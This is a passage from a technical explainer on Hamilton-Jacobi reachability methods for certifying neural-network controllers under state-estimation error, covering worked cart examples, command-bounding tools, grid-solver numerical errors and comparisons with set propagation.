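For this step, Lin and colleagues rely on a theorem by Choi and colleagues, who used a lower Hamiltonian for a different purpose, to analyze a plant with unknown dynamics. Choi and colleagues start from recorded velocities and allow each one to have changed by as much as a Lipschitz constant permits. This constant limits how fast the dynamics vary with the state. Their proof treats the unknown part of the velocity as the move of a fictitious opponent, and the real plant as an opponent that does not always make the worst move.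 *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) restates the result.

A sound lower bound can still leave out much of the true safe set. In a simulated flight-test programme for the tiltrotor, every set that Choi and colleagues certified was inside the true one, but after 20 rounds of data collection they had recovered 51.6% of its volume.

Command sets don't depend on V, so an engineer can compute them all before the solver starts. If U(x) is a box and f is linear in the commands, ∇V · f reaches its minimum at a corner of the box, where each command takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if it is negative.

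### The tube of the two-neuron network

The network π(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) gives 0 for z below 0, z itself between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. Let it push a cart to the right while a slope pulls the cart left at 0.6 metres per second, towards a drop at x = 0:

dx/dt = π(x + e) − 0.6, with |e| ≤ 0.5, l(x) = x and T = 2

This is a poor controller, since it pushes least when the drop is closest, but its tube is easy to find by hand.

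Start with the sign of the gradient. Two carts that experience the same errors can never overtake each other, so V rises with x and its gradient is positive. The worst error is therefore the one that gives the smallest push. Since π never decreases, that error is e = −0.5, and the worst velocity is

- −0.6 for x below 0.5, where the network gives no push;
- x − 0.5 − 0.6 = x − 1.1 for x between 0.5 and 1.5;
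- +0.4 for x above 1.5.

The velocity is zero at x = 1.1. A cart that starts beyond this point moves away from the drop even under the worst error, so the tube does not extend past 1.1, however long the horizon.

For T = 2 the tube ends earlier, because carts just below 1.1 move slowly at first. Let y = 1.1 − x be the cart's distance from the balance point. Then dy/dt = y, so y grows exponentially and takes ln(0.6/y) seconds to reach 0.6, which is where x = 0.5. From there the cart needs another 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 seconds to reach the drop. The edge of the tube is the start for which the two times add up to 2 seconds:

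ln(0.6/y) = 1.167, so y = 0.6 · e^(−1.167) = 0.187 and x = 0.913

The value function near this edge is V(x, t) = 0.5 − 0.6(T − t) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/(1.1 − x)). Its time derivative is 0.6 and its gradient is 0.6/(1.1 − x). Multiplying the gradient by the worst velocity, x − 1.1, gives H = −0.6, so ∂V/∂t + H = 0 as required.

Now replace the network with ranges from interval arithmetic. At state x, the estimate lies between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5. The lower limit on the command is the smallest output of the first neuron minus the largest output of the second:

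ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x + 0.5 − 1) = 0

The two terms cancel at every x because interval arithmetic again ignores that both neurons receive the same estimate. The worst velocity becomes −0.6 everywhere, V becomes x − 0.6(T − t), and the tube ends at 1.2. This tube grows by 0.6 metres for every extra second of horizon, so with T = 10 it reaches 6 metres, though the true tube still ends at 1.1. At x = 2, for example, every estimate is at least 1.5, so the real network always pushes at full strength and the cart moves away at 0.4 metres per second.

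Linear relaxation can do much better. Its lower limit is exact for x of 0.5 or more. Below 0.5, the estimate may be negative, and the limit depends on the slope of the lower line for the first neuron. With a slope of 0, the limit is exact there too. With a slope of 1, the limit is x − 0.5, which is a push to the left that the network cannot produce, and the tube then ends at 0.951.

| Assumption about the command | Edge of the tube, T = 2 | Limit for long horizons |
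|---|---|---|
| Best possible command between 0 and 1 (the game) | 0 | 0 |
| Network with perfect estimates | 0.519 | 0.6 |
| Network with errors up to 0.5, exact | 0.913 | 1.1 |
| Linear relaxation with a slope of 1 | 0.951 | 1.1 |
| Interval arithmetic | 1.2 | none |
| Sampled errors that reach only −0.4 | 0.842 | 1.0 |

The first row shows that a good controller could keep every cart with x > 0 out of the drop, but this network lets carts fall in from up to 0.9 metres away. The last row gives the only unsound approximation in the table. If a random sample of errors reaches only −0.4, the solver's tube omits 7 centimetres of unsafe track.

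Interval arithmetic is easy to fix here by splitting the range of errors. With two equal pieces, the lower limit on the command is exact up to x = 1, so the tube for T = 2 is correct at 0.913. Beyond x = 1 the limit stays at 0.5, which is less than the slope's pull of 0.6, so for long horizons the tube still grows, though only by 0.1 metres per second. With three pieces the limit rises to 0.667. This is still well below the true command of 1 for distant carts, but it exceeds the slope's pull, so the tube is exact for every horizon. The bounds on the command only have to be tight enough to determine which way the cart moves, so computing tighter ones would not improve the tube.

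### What a box of commands forgets

The cart has one command, so its command set is an interval, which a box describes exactly. With several commands, a box gives only the range of each one and omits which values occur together.

Suppose two motors push the cart against a pull of 0.5 metres per second, giving dx/dt = u₁ + u₂ − 0.5. An error in the estimate makes the network shift effort from one motor to the other, so that u₁ = 0.3 + s and u₂ = 0.3 − s, with s anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The sum is always 0.6, so the cart always moves away from the drop at 0.1 metres per second. But each command ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the box contains the corner where both are 0.1 and the cart rolls towards the drop at 0.3 metres per second. With T = 2, the box gives a tube that ends at x = 0.6, while the true tube is just the failure set.

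Lin and colleagues suggest using the convex hull of the commands, the smallest convex set that contains them. In the example, the hull is the line segment on which the commands add up to 0.6, and it gives the exact tube. The same holds for every plant whose dynamics are linear in the commands, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Convex hulls of network outputs are hard to compute, though. Bounding a few sums and differences of commands, as well as the commands themselves, takes less computation and still improves on the box by removing some of its corners.

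One can also bound the whole product ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d) directly, without the command set. Li, Zhong and colleagues explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) that alpha-beta-CROWN accepts any function made of supported operations, including products, sines and cosines, not just networks. It carries linear bounds backwards through the controller and dynamics together, so the two motors' opposite reactions cancel before any information about them is lost. At a fixed state the only inputs are e and d, which usually have few components, so splitting their ranges to tighten a loose bound should take comparatively little compute.

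However, such a bound holds for only one gradient. The solver must finish each time step before the gradient for the next is available, so the engineer can no longer compute all the bounds in advance. A sensible compromise is to use boxes first and bound the full product only near the edge of the tube, where a tighter H could change a state's classification from unsafe to safe.

The routine Li and colleagues describe also starts with a gradient search for violations. In a Hamiltonian calculation, the lowest value such a search finds is an upper limit on H, and the certified bound is a lower limit. The gap between them is the most by which the certified bound could underestimate H at that state. As with sampled commands, a value below the certified bound would reveal a fault in the software.

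*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) explains that methods that push boxes of states forward may lose further accuracy by bounding the plant and the controller separately, which ignores how the two interact. Suppose the plant drifts outwards at a rate x and the controller adds −1.5x, so the true velocity is −0.5x. For x between −1 and 1, separate bounds give velocities between −2.5 and 2.5, a range five times as wide as the true one. A Hamilton-Jacobi solver avoids this loss at its grid points, again because it works state by state.

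### A learned plant with perfect estimates

In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, an early study of networks in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, Gupta and Hwang (2020) assumed that the plant's dynamics were unknown. They trained one network to predict how the state changes and a second to control the plant. The disturbance d represented the first network's prediction error, and there was no estimation error.

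To bound d, they compared predictions with observed changes on validation data that they had kept out of the training, and took three standard deviations either way in each coordinate. Because the controller read the true state, they could simply run both networks at each grid state. For a failure set, the worst prediction error then has a formula:

H = ∇V · f̂(x, π(x)) − (|p₁| d̄₁ + … + |pₙ| d̄ₙ)

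where f̂ is the learned model, pᵢ is the i-th component of ∇V, and d̄ᵢ is the error bound in that coordinate.

In the first task, a ground robot with two state variables had to drive past two rectangular obstacles. Gupta and Hwang trained three models of the plant, on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples, and three controllers for each model. They first computed a forward tube from the set of starting states and, if it met an obstacle, a backward tube from the obstacles to find which starts were safe. All nine controllers could steer the robot into the second obstacle but not the first, and forward tubes for the true dynamics gave the same results. One controller had no safe starting states. In the second task, an aerial vehicle with three state variables had to avoid two cylindrical obstacles. Its controller was also unsafe, and the backward tube gave a smaller set of safe starts than Gupta and Hwang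 found by sampling trajectories.

The share of safe starting states showed no consistent trend as the number of training samples or episodes increased, even though training penalised collisions. This supports checking each finished network separately.

Gupta and Hwang describe their tube as exact, and in one respect the word is fair. Their method doesn't force the tube into the shape of a polyhedron, as several earlier methods did, so a curved or indented boundary causes no systematic error. But the tube is an approximation in other ways:

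- Their solver replaces derivatives with differences between grid points and uses the Lax-Friedrichs scheme, which adds artificial smoothing to keep the calculation stable.
- The tube belongs to the learned model plus an error set, and that set comes from a finite sample. Three standard deviations cover 99.7% of errors in one coordinate if the errors are Gaussian, and possibly fewer if they are not.
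- The model predicts the change over one time step, while the equation treats its output as a velocity. The two differ even when the prediction is perfect.

The paper's results also show small discrepancies between the computed and sampled safe starting states for the second and third models. The first model, which had the least training data and the widest error bounds, matched best. It would be safer to call the tube a close numerical approximation for a learned model.

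A second problem is that both tubes, as printed, contain the states for which the trajectory condition holds *for all* d in the error set. This is right for a goal, which should be reached whatever the error, but wrong for a failure set, because a state is unsafe if *some* error leads to failure. For example, the cart rolls towards the drop at a speed between 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second. With T = 2, every allowed speed takes it over the edge only if it starts at x ≤ 0.8, but some allowed speed does so from anywhere up to x = 1.2. Under the printed definition, the states between 0.8 and 1.2 would wrongly count as safe.

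The paper's main equation also takes a maximum over d. Gupta and Hwang add that for an unsafe target the error must minimise the Hamiltonian instead, and with that change the equation computes the correct tube. The cautious result for the aerial vehicle is consistent with the corrected version, though numerical error could also explain it. For the ground robot, the error bounds were at most about 0.004, so the two versions may have produced nearly the same picture. A reimplementation should follow the remark about unsafe targets rather than the printed definitions.

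### RoVer-CoRe and its assumption about errors

Lin and colleagues added the estimation error. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, treats the sensor, the estimator and the controller as one block inside the plant:

dx/dt = f(x, π(q(p(x), e)), d)

Here p turns the true state into an observation, such as a camera image, and q turns the observation into an estimate. The only external inputs are e and d, so the closed-loop Hamiltonian applies. The analysis computes the minimum exactly if the controller is simple enough, and otherwise uses a box of commands.

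For a camera, p would have to describe the image that the aircraft or rover sees at every state, which nobody can write down. Lin and colleagues therefore assume an *additive error*: the estimate is x̂ = x + e, with e inside a fixed box E. This removes the images from the problem, but also any information about where the estimator does badly. If a shadow causes large errors on one stretch of runway, the bound has to allow those errors everywhere. The equation would also work if E varied with x, but the engineer would then need enough test data in each region to measure a separate bound.

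Rober, Rose and How (2026) argue in *GUARDIAN* that the combined block is difficult to obtain for complicated control pipelines, so they move the analysis to run time. Their system takes the current image and a limit on how far an attacker may have altered it, bounds the estimator's output with CROWN, and adds a margin for the estimator's ordinary error. This gives a set of possible states. The system then checks the proposed command against a value function from the game and overrides the command if any state in the set could become unsafe.

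In a simulated taxiing test, altered images drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the filter kept it on and took about 0.03 seconds per step. The guarantee covers plants with a single command and requires that, near the edge of the safe set, one direction of steering be safe for all the states in question. The margin for ordinary errors comes from calibration data, so Rober and colleagues still need a measured bound. Their result also doesn't establish whether the controller is safe by itself, because the filter overrides it.

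### Taxiing: an exact Hamiltonian

In RoVer-CoRe's first case study, the network estimates an aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading θ from images taken by a wing-mounted camera. The controller is a formula applied to those estimates, u = tan(a p̂ + b θ̂), with a = −0.013 and b = −0.44. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and fails if it gets 10 metres from the centreline.

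The worst error is easy to find here, because the tangent rises steadily over the relevant range. Let β be the component of ∇V for the heading. The minimum requires the lowest turning rate if β is positive and the highest if β is negative, and either way both errors sit at the ends of their ranges:

e_p = −sign(βa) · ē_p and e_θ = −sign(βb) · ē_θ

Substituting these values gives H without a search or a bounding tool. Lin and colleagues solved the equation on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states for a horizon of 20 seconds, which took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor. Neither the controller nor the failure set depends on the third state variable, the position along the runway, so a two-dimensional grid would have been enough. The short computing time is therefore weak evidence of how long harder problems would take.

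They repeated the calculation with wider and wider error bounds. The starting state, on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, was safe at a coverage of 0.9968 but not at 0.997.

The controller's formula shows why heading errors are so damaging. If the position error e_p and the heading error e_θ are constant, the aircraft settles where its turning rate and true heading are both zero, at p = −e_p − (b/a) e_θ. The ratio b/a is about 34, so a constant heading error of 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees, moves the aircraft 3.4 metres to one side, and an error of 0.3 radians takes it off the runway.

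Lin and colleagues also varied a and b and found controllers that kept the starting state safe at a coverage of 0.997. The others failed in two ways. Some responded too strongly to the heading, so the aircraft drifted away while its estimated state appeared aligned, as expected from the ratio b/a. Others responded too strongly to the distance from the centreline and overcorrected. Because H is exact, the calculation also returns the sequence of errors that causes each failure, which an engineer can replay in a simulator.

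### The rover: command bounds from a network

The second case study introduces a neural network controller. While the rover's headlights are off, its position error grows, and its heading error grows by 0.02 radians per second. Lin and colleagues compared two controllers. One was a model predictive controller, which plans a short path ahead and carries out the first command. Its commands were stored in a table on a grid. The other was a network they had trained to imitate it.

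They could look up every command the allowed errors might select from the table, but for the network they computed ranges of its output with α,β-CROWN. The error grows with time, so each state needs a separate range at each moment. The grid therefore had 100 points in each of three state variables and in time, or 100 million in all. Computing the ranges took about 30 minutes, and solving the equation took about 20 seconds.

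At every horizon, the network's tubes were larger than those of the controller it imitates. Lin and colleagues attribute this to imperfect imitation and loose ranges. Only the imperfect imitation is a real danger, since loose ranges just add false alarms. Those false alarms are due to the bounding tool, because the turning rate is a single command and the box therefore loses no information. The published tubes don't separate the two causes. One could take states that lie in the network's tube but outside the imitated controller's tube and search for errors that make the network crash. Finding a crash would prove that a state is unsafe, and tighter ranges might show that some of the remaining states are safe.

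Lin and colleagues also compared the equation with random simulation, using the table-based controller. From each grid state they ran 10,000 trajectories with errors drawn uniformly from the allowed range, and recorded the closest approach to an obstacle. The simulated tube missed many unsafe states. For several of them, the researchers show errors that lead to a collision, so the equation had correctly classified those states as unsafe. A collision may require errors that push in the same direction for seconds at a time, which independent random draws rarely produce. The simulated tube had stopped changing after a tenth of the runs, so an engineer checking for convergence would have accepted it.

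The rover's guarantee covers 5 seconds, during which it travels 5 metres in a field 20 metres long. Lin and colleagues extended its use by deciding when the headlights should come on. The rover is modelled as having no estimation error with the lights on, so a state outside the tube for perfect estimates is safe as long as the lights stay on. Lin and colleagues used that tube as a new failure set and computed, for each state, how long the rover could drive in the dark before some sequence of errors could take it into the tube. Switching the lights on just before then kept the rover safe when it started from the same states that had led to collisions. The lights had to come on slightly earlier for the network than for the controller it had learned from.

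## Solving the equation on a grid and finding its numerical errors

A level-set solver stores V at the nodes of a grid and interpolates between them. The edge of the tube is the level set V = 0, which gives the solver its name. Command ranges that are too wide can only enlarge the tube, but grid errors can also shrink it.

The earlier cart, which rolls left at 0.6 metres per second towards a pothole between −0.3 and 0, is enough to show this. For T = 2, its tube runs from −0.3 to 1.2. The signed distance to the pothole is l(x) = |x + 0.15| − 0.15. The grid nodes are 0.1 metres apart, with one at the centre of the pothole.

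### One step of the solver

The solver first evaluates l at every node, which gives V at time T. It then steps backwards in time, and at each step it does the following:

1. It estimates the gradient at each node twice, from the neighbour on the left (p⁻) and from the neighbour on the right (p⁺).
2. It combines the two estimates into a numerical Hamiltonian Ĥ.
3. It adds Δt · Ĥ to V, where Δt is the time step.
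4. It replaces the result with l wherever the result exceeds l.

At each time step, the solver computes V_new = min{ l, V + Δt · Ĥ(p⁻, p⁺) }. Taking the minimum with l keeps V at or below l, so the solver computes the reachable tube rather than the reachable set for exactly time T.

An *upwind* scheme uses the gradient on the side towards which the plant is moving, because the rest of the trajectory lies there. For the cart this is the left side, so Ĥ = −0.6 p⁻. With Δt = 0.1 seconds the update before the cap becomes

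V_new(x) = 0.4 V(x) + 0.6 V(x − 0.1)

This is linear interpolation at the point 6 centimetres to the left, where the cart will be a tenth of a second later.

The interpolation only works if that point lies between the two nodes, so the cart can cross at most one cell per step, which limits Δt to 0.167 seconds. With a longer step, the weight of V(x) turns negative and small errors grow until the values blow up, which is easy to notice. On the home page of *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods*, a widely used MATLAB solver, Mitchell attributes most blow-ups to the initial values, boundary conditions, dynamics or time step in the user's own code.

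With several state variables, each variable's speed is divided by its grid spacing, and the sum of these ratios must be at most 1/Δt. The rover drives at 1 metre per second and, in one of the tests by Lin and colleagues, turns at up to 1 radian per second. Its grid has spacings of about 0.2 metres, 0.1 metres and 0.06 radians, so the longest stable step is about 0.03 seconds, and a horizon of 5 seconds takes about 150 steps.

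The upwind side is not always obvious. If an estimation error can send the plant either way, the worst direction depends on the gradient, which the solver is still trying to estimate. The *Lax-Friedrichs* scheme, which Gupta and Hwang used, avoids the choice by averaging the two gradients and adding a correction:

Ĥ = H((p⁻ + p⁺)/2) + α (p⁺ − p⁻)/2

Each state variable has its own such correction, and α must be at least the plant's largest speed in that direction. For the cart, α = 0.6 gives the upwind scheme again. *The Python LevelSet Toolbox (LevelSetPy)* (2024) combines the Lax-Friedrichs scheme with upwind gradients and Runge-Kutta time stepping, which evaluates Ĥ several times per step for greater accuracy.

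### Dissipation

The correction in the Lax-Friedrichs scheme acts like diffusion. It raises V where V curves upwards, such as at the bottom of a valley, and lowers V where V curves downwards, such as along a ridge. Engineers call this numerical dissipation. *Finite Difference Schemes*, a text from the Vienna University of Technology, notes that an artificial diffusion term often rounds corners significantly.

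Dissipation fills in the valley that an obstacle makes in V, which shrinks the tube. It also lowers the ridge between two rocks, which can close a gap that the rover could safely use. It can therefore be unsound on one side of a rock and conservative on the other.

The upwind scheme can be solved by hand for the pothole. The true V has a local minimum of −0.15 at x = 1.05, because a cart that starts there reaches the centre of the pothole after exactly 2 seconds.

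| Spacing (m) | Time step (s) | Error in V at x = 1.05 | Unsafe track declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.086 | 4 cm |
| 0.1 | close to 0 | 0.137 | 13 cm |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.061 | 2 cm |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.5 cm |

All the errors are in the unsafe direction. In the first row the cart moves exactly one cell per step, so the solver never interpolates and the answer is exact. Shorter time steps make the result worse here because they add interpolations. An engineer who cuts the time step as a precaution, without refining the grid, would lose 13 centimetres of the tube instead of 4.

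Loose command ranges also increase the dissipation, because they raise the largest speed the solver has to allow for, and therefore α. A range that is conservative in the Hamiltonian can thus introduce a small unsound error through the numerical scheme.

More elaborate schemes, such as WENO, estimate each gradient from several nodes and give more weight to the smoother side. They reduce dissipation considerably where V is smooth. But in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) point out that kinks in V cause inaccuracies even with these schemes, and that it is hard to predict how fine a grid must be.

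### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Crandall and Lions (1984), in *Two approximations of solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi equations*, proved that a class of grid schemes converges to the viscosity solution, with an explicit rate. Ishida and Lavenant (2023), in *Quantitative convergence of a discretization of dynamic optimal transport*, restate the theorem: the largest error at any node is at most C√h, where h is the time step. It requires four things:

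- The scheme is *consistent*, meaning that it gives the exact answer when V is linear.
- The scheme is *monotone*, meaning that raising V at any node never lowers a value at the next step.
- The starting function, here l, is Lipschitz, so its slope is bounded.
- The ratio of time step to spacing stays fixed as the grid gets finer.

Monotonicity requires both the limit on the time step and the lower limit on α. The theorem therefore covers schemes with a lot of dissipation and excludes high-order schemes like WENO, which are usually more accurate but not monotone.

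The original theorem covers Hamiltonians that depend only on the gradient. *Approximation Schemes for Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (Souganidis, 1983) extended it to Hamiltonians that also depend on time and state, provided they don't change arbitrarily fast with the state. The extended theorem applies directly to the equation with min{0, H} in place of H.

In the table, the error in V falls by a factor of 1.4 each time the spacing and the time step halve. This is the square-root rate, so the error here shrinks no faster than the theorem guarantees. Halving the error requires four times as many grid points per axis. With three state variables, that means 64 times as many grid points in total and, because the time steps are shorter too, 256 times as much computation.

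None of this bounds the error on the grid in use, because the theorem proves that a constant C exists but doesn't give a useful value for it. C depends on the scheme, the Hamiltonian, and the size and slope of l. If C were 1 for the rover, a step of 0.03 seconds would give a bound of 0.17 metres, but nobody has shown that it is. Adding up the worst interpolation error of every step does give a rigorous bound. For the pothole, with a spacing and time step of 0.1, that bound is 0.96 metres, while the actual error is 0.086 metres.

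*$L^p$ Estimates for Numerical Approximation of Convex Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2025) includes a bound on the error averaged over the domain. The largest error matters more for safety, because V can be accurate on average and still be wrong around a small obstacle.

### An obstacle between two nodes

The grid can introduce errors before the first time step. If a post 0.05 metres wide stands midway between two nodes 0.1 metres apart, each node is 0.025 metres from the post's surface, so l = +0.025 at both. Interpolation then gives +0.025 everywhere between them, even inside the post, so the computation treats the post as free space.

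The solver can't recover a post that falls between grid points. Each step of a monotone scheme, such as the upwind scheme, takes weighted averages of existing values, so V never falls below the lowest value of l on the grid. If the post is the only obstacle, the solver marks every state as safe for every horizon, and the output looks smooth.

The remedy is to lower l at every node by the Lipschitz constant of l times half the spacing. Signed distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the correction here is 0.05. Both nodes then have l = −0.025 and the post reappears, but the interpolated function marks 0.15 metres of track as failure instead of 0.05.

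This correction is always enough, because linear interpolation between two nodes can exceed a function with Lipschitz constant 1 by at most half the spacing. With several state variables, the bound is half the diagonal of a cell. The rover's obstacles don't depend on its heading, so only the two position spacings count, and lowering l by about 0.11 metres is enough. The correction makes the sampling of l sound, but it doesn't cover the dissipation that follows.

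### Do command sets at the nodes cover the cells?

The same problem affects the network, because a range of commands that is valid at two neighbouring grid nodes may not be valid between them. Three ReLU neurons can reverse a command over a strip 5 centimetres wide without changing it at the nodes on either side.

Estimation error often closes this gap. If the box of possible estimates is at least as wide as a cell in every coordinate, the boxes around a cell's corners overlap and together contain every estimate that can occur from anywhere inside the cell. The union of the corners' command sets therefore contains every command the network can give from inside the cell. Using this union throughout the cell is sound and needs no new calls to the bounding tool.

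Lin and colleagues bounded the rover's commands only at the grid nodes. After the headlights go off, the box of estimates takes 1 second to grow as wide as the larger position spacing and about 1.6 seconds to grow as wide as the heading spacing. The ranges at the nodes therefore do not by themselves cover the cells during the first 1.6 seconds of darkness, or at any time if the estimates are perfect.

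A more general solution is to enlarge each box of estimates by half a cell in every direction before bounding the network. The range at a node then covers every state nearer to it than to any other node, but is somewhat more conservative. The plant's velocity also varies within a cell and must be bounded in the same way.

### Memory and decomposition

All these errors shrink on a finer grid, but memory soon sets a limit. As *Computation of Reachable Sets Based on Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation with Running Cost Function* (2021) notes, storage is proportional to the product of the numbers of points on all the axes. With 100 points per axis and 4 bytes per value, one copy of V needs:

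| State variables | Nodes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 4 MB |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 40 GB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB |

Storing a lower and an upper limit for one command takes twice as much memory again. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the memory by 8 with three state variables and by 64 with six.

Gupta and Hwang mention that the toolbox they used has produced results for systems with ten state variables. A full grid in ten dimensions would need about 40 terabytes even with only 20 points per axis, so these results almost certainly rely on splitting the system into parts.

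*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) calls a part a *self-contained subsystem* if its motion depends only on its own state variables and inputs. Two subsystems may share a variable. For example, a vehicle with position (x, y) and heading θ splits into (x, θ) and (y, θ) if its turning rate doesn't depend on x or y. The engineer solves a two-variable problem for each subsystem and combines the tubes.

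Whether the combination is exact depends on the failure set and on who chooses the inputs. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) covers sets that the control is meant to drive the system into. The combination is exact if reaching the target in either subsystem is enough, even when the subsystems share a control. If both subsystems must be in their targets at once and they share a control, the full set can't be recovered from the subsystems' sets.

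In a test of a fixed controller, the estimation error and the disturbance act as the control inputs that drive the system toward the failure set. If failure in either subsystem counts as failure, the union of the subsystems' tubes is exact. If failure requires both, as for a rectangular obstacle in x and y, the intersection of the tubes is sound but conservative, because the two subsystems may reach their targets under different errors or at different times.

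The dangerous case arises in the game, where the control tries to avoid failure. Suppose two walls close in on a cart from either side at 0.5 metres per second each, and the cart can drive at up to 1 metre per second. The cart can outrun either wall alone, so neither subsystem's tube extends beyond the wall itself. If the gap between the walls is 1.8 metres, both subsystems classify the cart as safe for T = 2, although the gap closes in 1.8 seconds and escaping one wall means driving into the other. This is the *leaking corner* problem. Near the corner where the edges of two tubes meet, each subsystem relies on a different command, and the plant can carry out only one.

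This conflict does not arise with a fixed network, because there is no control left to choose. But a fixed network usually rules out the decomposition, because its command depends on every variable it reads. The rover's network reads x, y and θ, so the turning rate in the (x, θ) subsystem depends on y. The taxiing aircraft is an exception, because its distance from the centreline and its heading form a self-contained subsystem. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) calls the need for self-contained subsystems a strong assumption even for ordinary plants.

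One can still split the system by treating the missing variable as unknown and allowing every command the network gives for any value of it. The result is sound, but if the network steers left around one rock and right around another, the command set includes both turns everywhere, and the tube could easily cover most of the field.

### Controllers that switch between commands

Some neural network controllers choose from a short list of commands. The ACAS Xu networks, for instance, score a few possible turns, and the aircraft's system picks the best. The command jumps where the best two scores are equal, and so does the rate of change of the plant's state.

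This breaks the assumption that the velocity is Lipschitz in the state. Solanki and colleagues use that assumption to ensure that each starting state has exactly one trajectory for given inputs, and Souganidis's error estimate needs a similar condition on the Hamiltonian. When the velocity jumps, V can also be discontinuous.

Suppose the drop is at x = 0, the estimate x̂ is always exact and T = 3. The controller drives the cart left at 0.4 metres per second when x̂ ≤ 1 and right at the same speed otherwise. A cart that starts at x = 1 goes over the edge after 2.5 seconds, while one that starts just to the right of x = 1 moves away from the edge. So V jumps from −0.2 to 1 at x = 1, which is also where the tube ends.

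On a grid with nodes at 0.95 and 1.05, the upwind scheme gives the correct values, −0.25 and 1.05. Interpolating between them puts the edge of the tube at 0.969, which wrongly classifies the last 3 centimetres of unsafe track as safe. Enlarging the estimates by half a cell, as above, fixes this. The calculation at 1.05 must then include both commands, which lowers the value there to −0.15 and moves the edge to 1.06, a conservative estimate.

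Estimation error moves the jump in V without smoothing it out. If the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the worst error can send the cart left from anywhere up to x = 1.5, so V jumps there instead. A continuous network can have the same problem. If its command swings from full left to full right over 1 centimetre, the theorem's conditions hold, but the Lipschitz constant is so large that the swing is indistinguishable from a jump on a grid with 10-centimetre cells.

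Some convergence results exist for velocity laws that change abruptly at a point. *Error estimates for finite difference schemes associated with Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (Guerand and Koumaiha, 2015) studies several lines that meet at a junction, each with its own Hamiltonian. It proves that monotone schemes converge, and recovers the square-root rate for some junction conditions. But a switching controller for a rover changes its command across surfaces in a three-dimensional state space, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

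### Checking a computed tube

No practical formula gives the error of a particular grid, so the simplest check is to solve again with half the spacing and a proportionally shorter time step. In the pothole example, doing this twice moves the edge of the tube from 1.16 to 1.18 and then to almost 1.20. If the edge moves outwards, the coarser tube was too small, and the size of the last move gives a rough idea of the remaining error. But agreement between two grids is weak evidence about details too small for either to resolve, because both may have missed the same post.

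Rollouts, which are simulated runs of the real network, can expose numerical errors that refinement misses. Applying the error and disturbance that minimise the solver's ∇V · f at each moment is a stronger test than applying random errors. If the lowest value of l along the run is well below V at the starting state, V is too high there. With the spacing and time step at 0.1, the solver gives V = +0.02 for a cart at x = 1.18, but a single rollout ends inside the pothole. At x = 1.05, the solver correctly reports the cart as unsafe, with V = −0.064, but the lowest l in the rollout is −0.15, which still reveals the dissipation.

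The edge of the grid needs a separate check because the outermost nodes lack a neighbour, so the solver has to make up a value for it. Ishida and Lavenant explain that part of the convergence proof fails at such a boundary, and they use a periodic domain to avoid it. The rule for choosing the missing value can change which states count as safe. Suppose the cart's grid begins at x = 0.05, just to the right of the pothole. If the solver copies the outermost value outwards, V stays at 0.05 or more and the whole track counts as safe. If it continues the slope instead, the tube ends at 1.2, which is correct in this case.

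Enlarging the domain at the same grid spacing and checking whether V changes in the region of interest shows whether the boundary matters. For example, the taxiing grid covers headings up to 0.49 radians either way, and a bad enough sequence of errors might turn the aircraft further. A second run with a wider range of headings would show whether the result for the starting state depends on the cut-off.

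It makes sense to first run the solver on a problem with a known answer. Mitchell (2004) did this in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, using problems with two and three state variables whose solutions have kinks. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, provides a harder benchmark, a pursuit between two identical vehicles. Its backward reach tube is nonconvex and has creases, but most of the tube's surface has a closed-form expression, so an engineer can directly measure the size and sign of the solver's error.

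## Choosing between Hamilton-Jacobi grids and set propagation

A typical quadrotor model has twelve state variables, so a grid with only ten points per axis would have a trillion nodes. Set propagation needs no grid. It starts from a set of initial states, usually a small box, and bounds the commands the network can output over that set. It then computes a set containing every state the plant can reach by the next control step, and repeats. If none of these sets touches the failure set, the initial states are safe up to the horizon.

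A proof by set propagation covers only the chosen initial states, whereas a Hamilton-Jacobi solver classifies every state on its grid. But if the software is correct, set propagation errs only on the side of caution, because each set contains all the states that can occur.

### Keeping states and commands together

The methods differ mainly in how they describe a set, and therefore in how much of the link between a state and the resulting command they keep. The two-neuron network from earlier, which gives π(x) = x between 0 and 1 and π(x) = 1 above that, shows why this link matters. In this example, a cart starts somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 and jumps left by π(x) metres once a second.

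A cart that starts at or below 1 lands at 0. A cart that starts at x > 1 moves back 1 metre and lands at x − 1. The next positions therefore fill the interval [0, 0.5]. The commands range from 0.5 to 1, and subtracting that range from the range of starting positions gives [−0.5, 1], which is three times as wide. The subtraction pairs the leftmost start with the largest jump, which no cart makes from there. If there is a drop at −0.1, the cart is safe, but this calculation cannot prove it because its interval extends past the drop.

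*Star sets* preserve the link between the command and the position. A star is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. In this example, the star is x = 1 + 0.5α, with α between −1 and 1. The network splits it into two pieces. The command is 1 + 0.5α when α is negative and 1 otherwise. Because the command and the position use the same α, subtracting the command from the position gives the exact difference, which is 0 for the first piece and 0.5α for the second.

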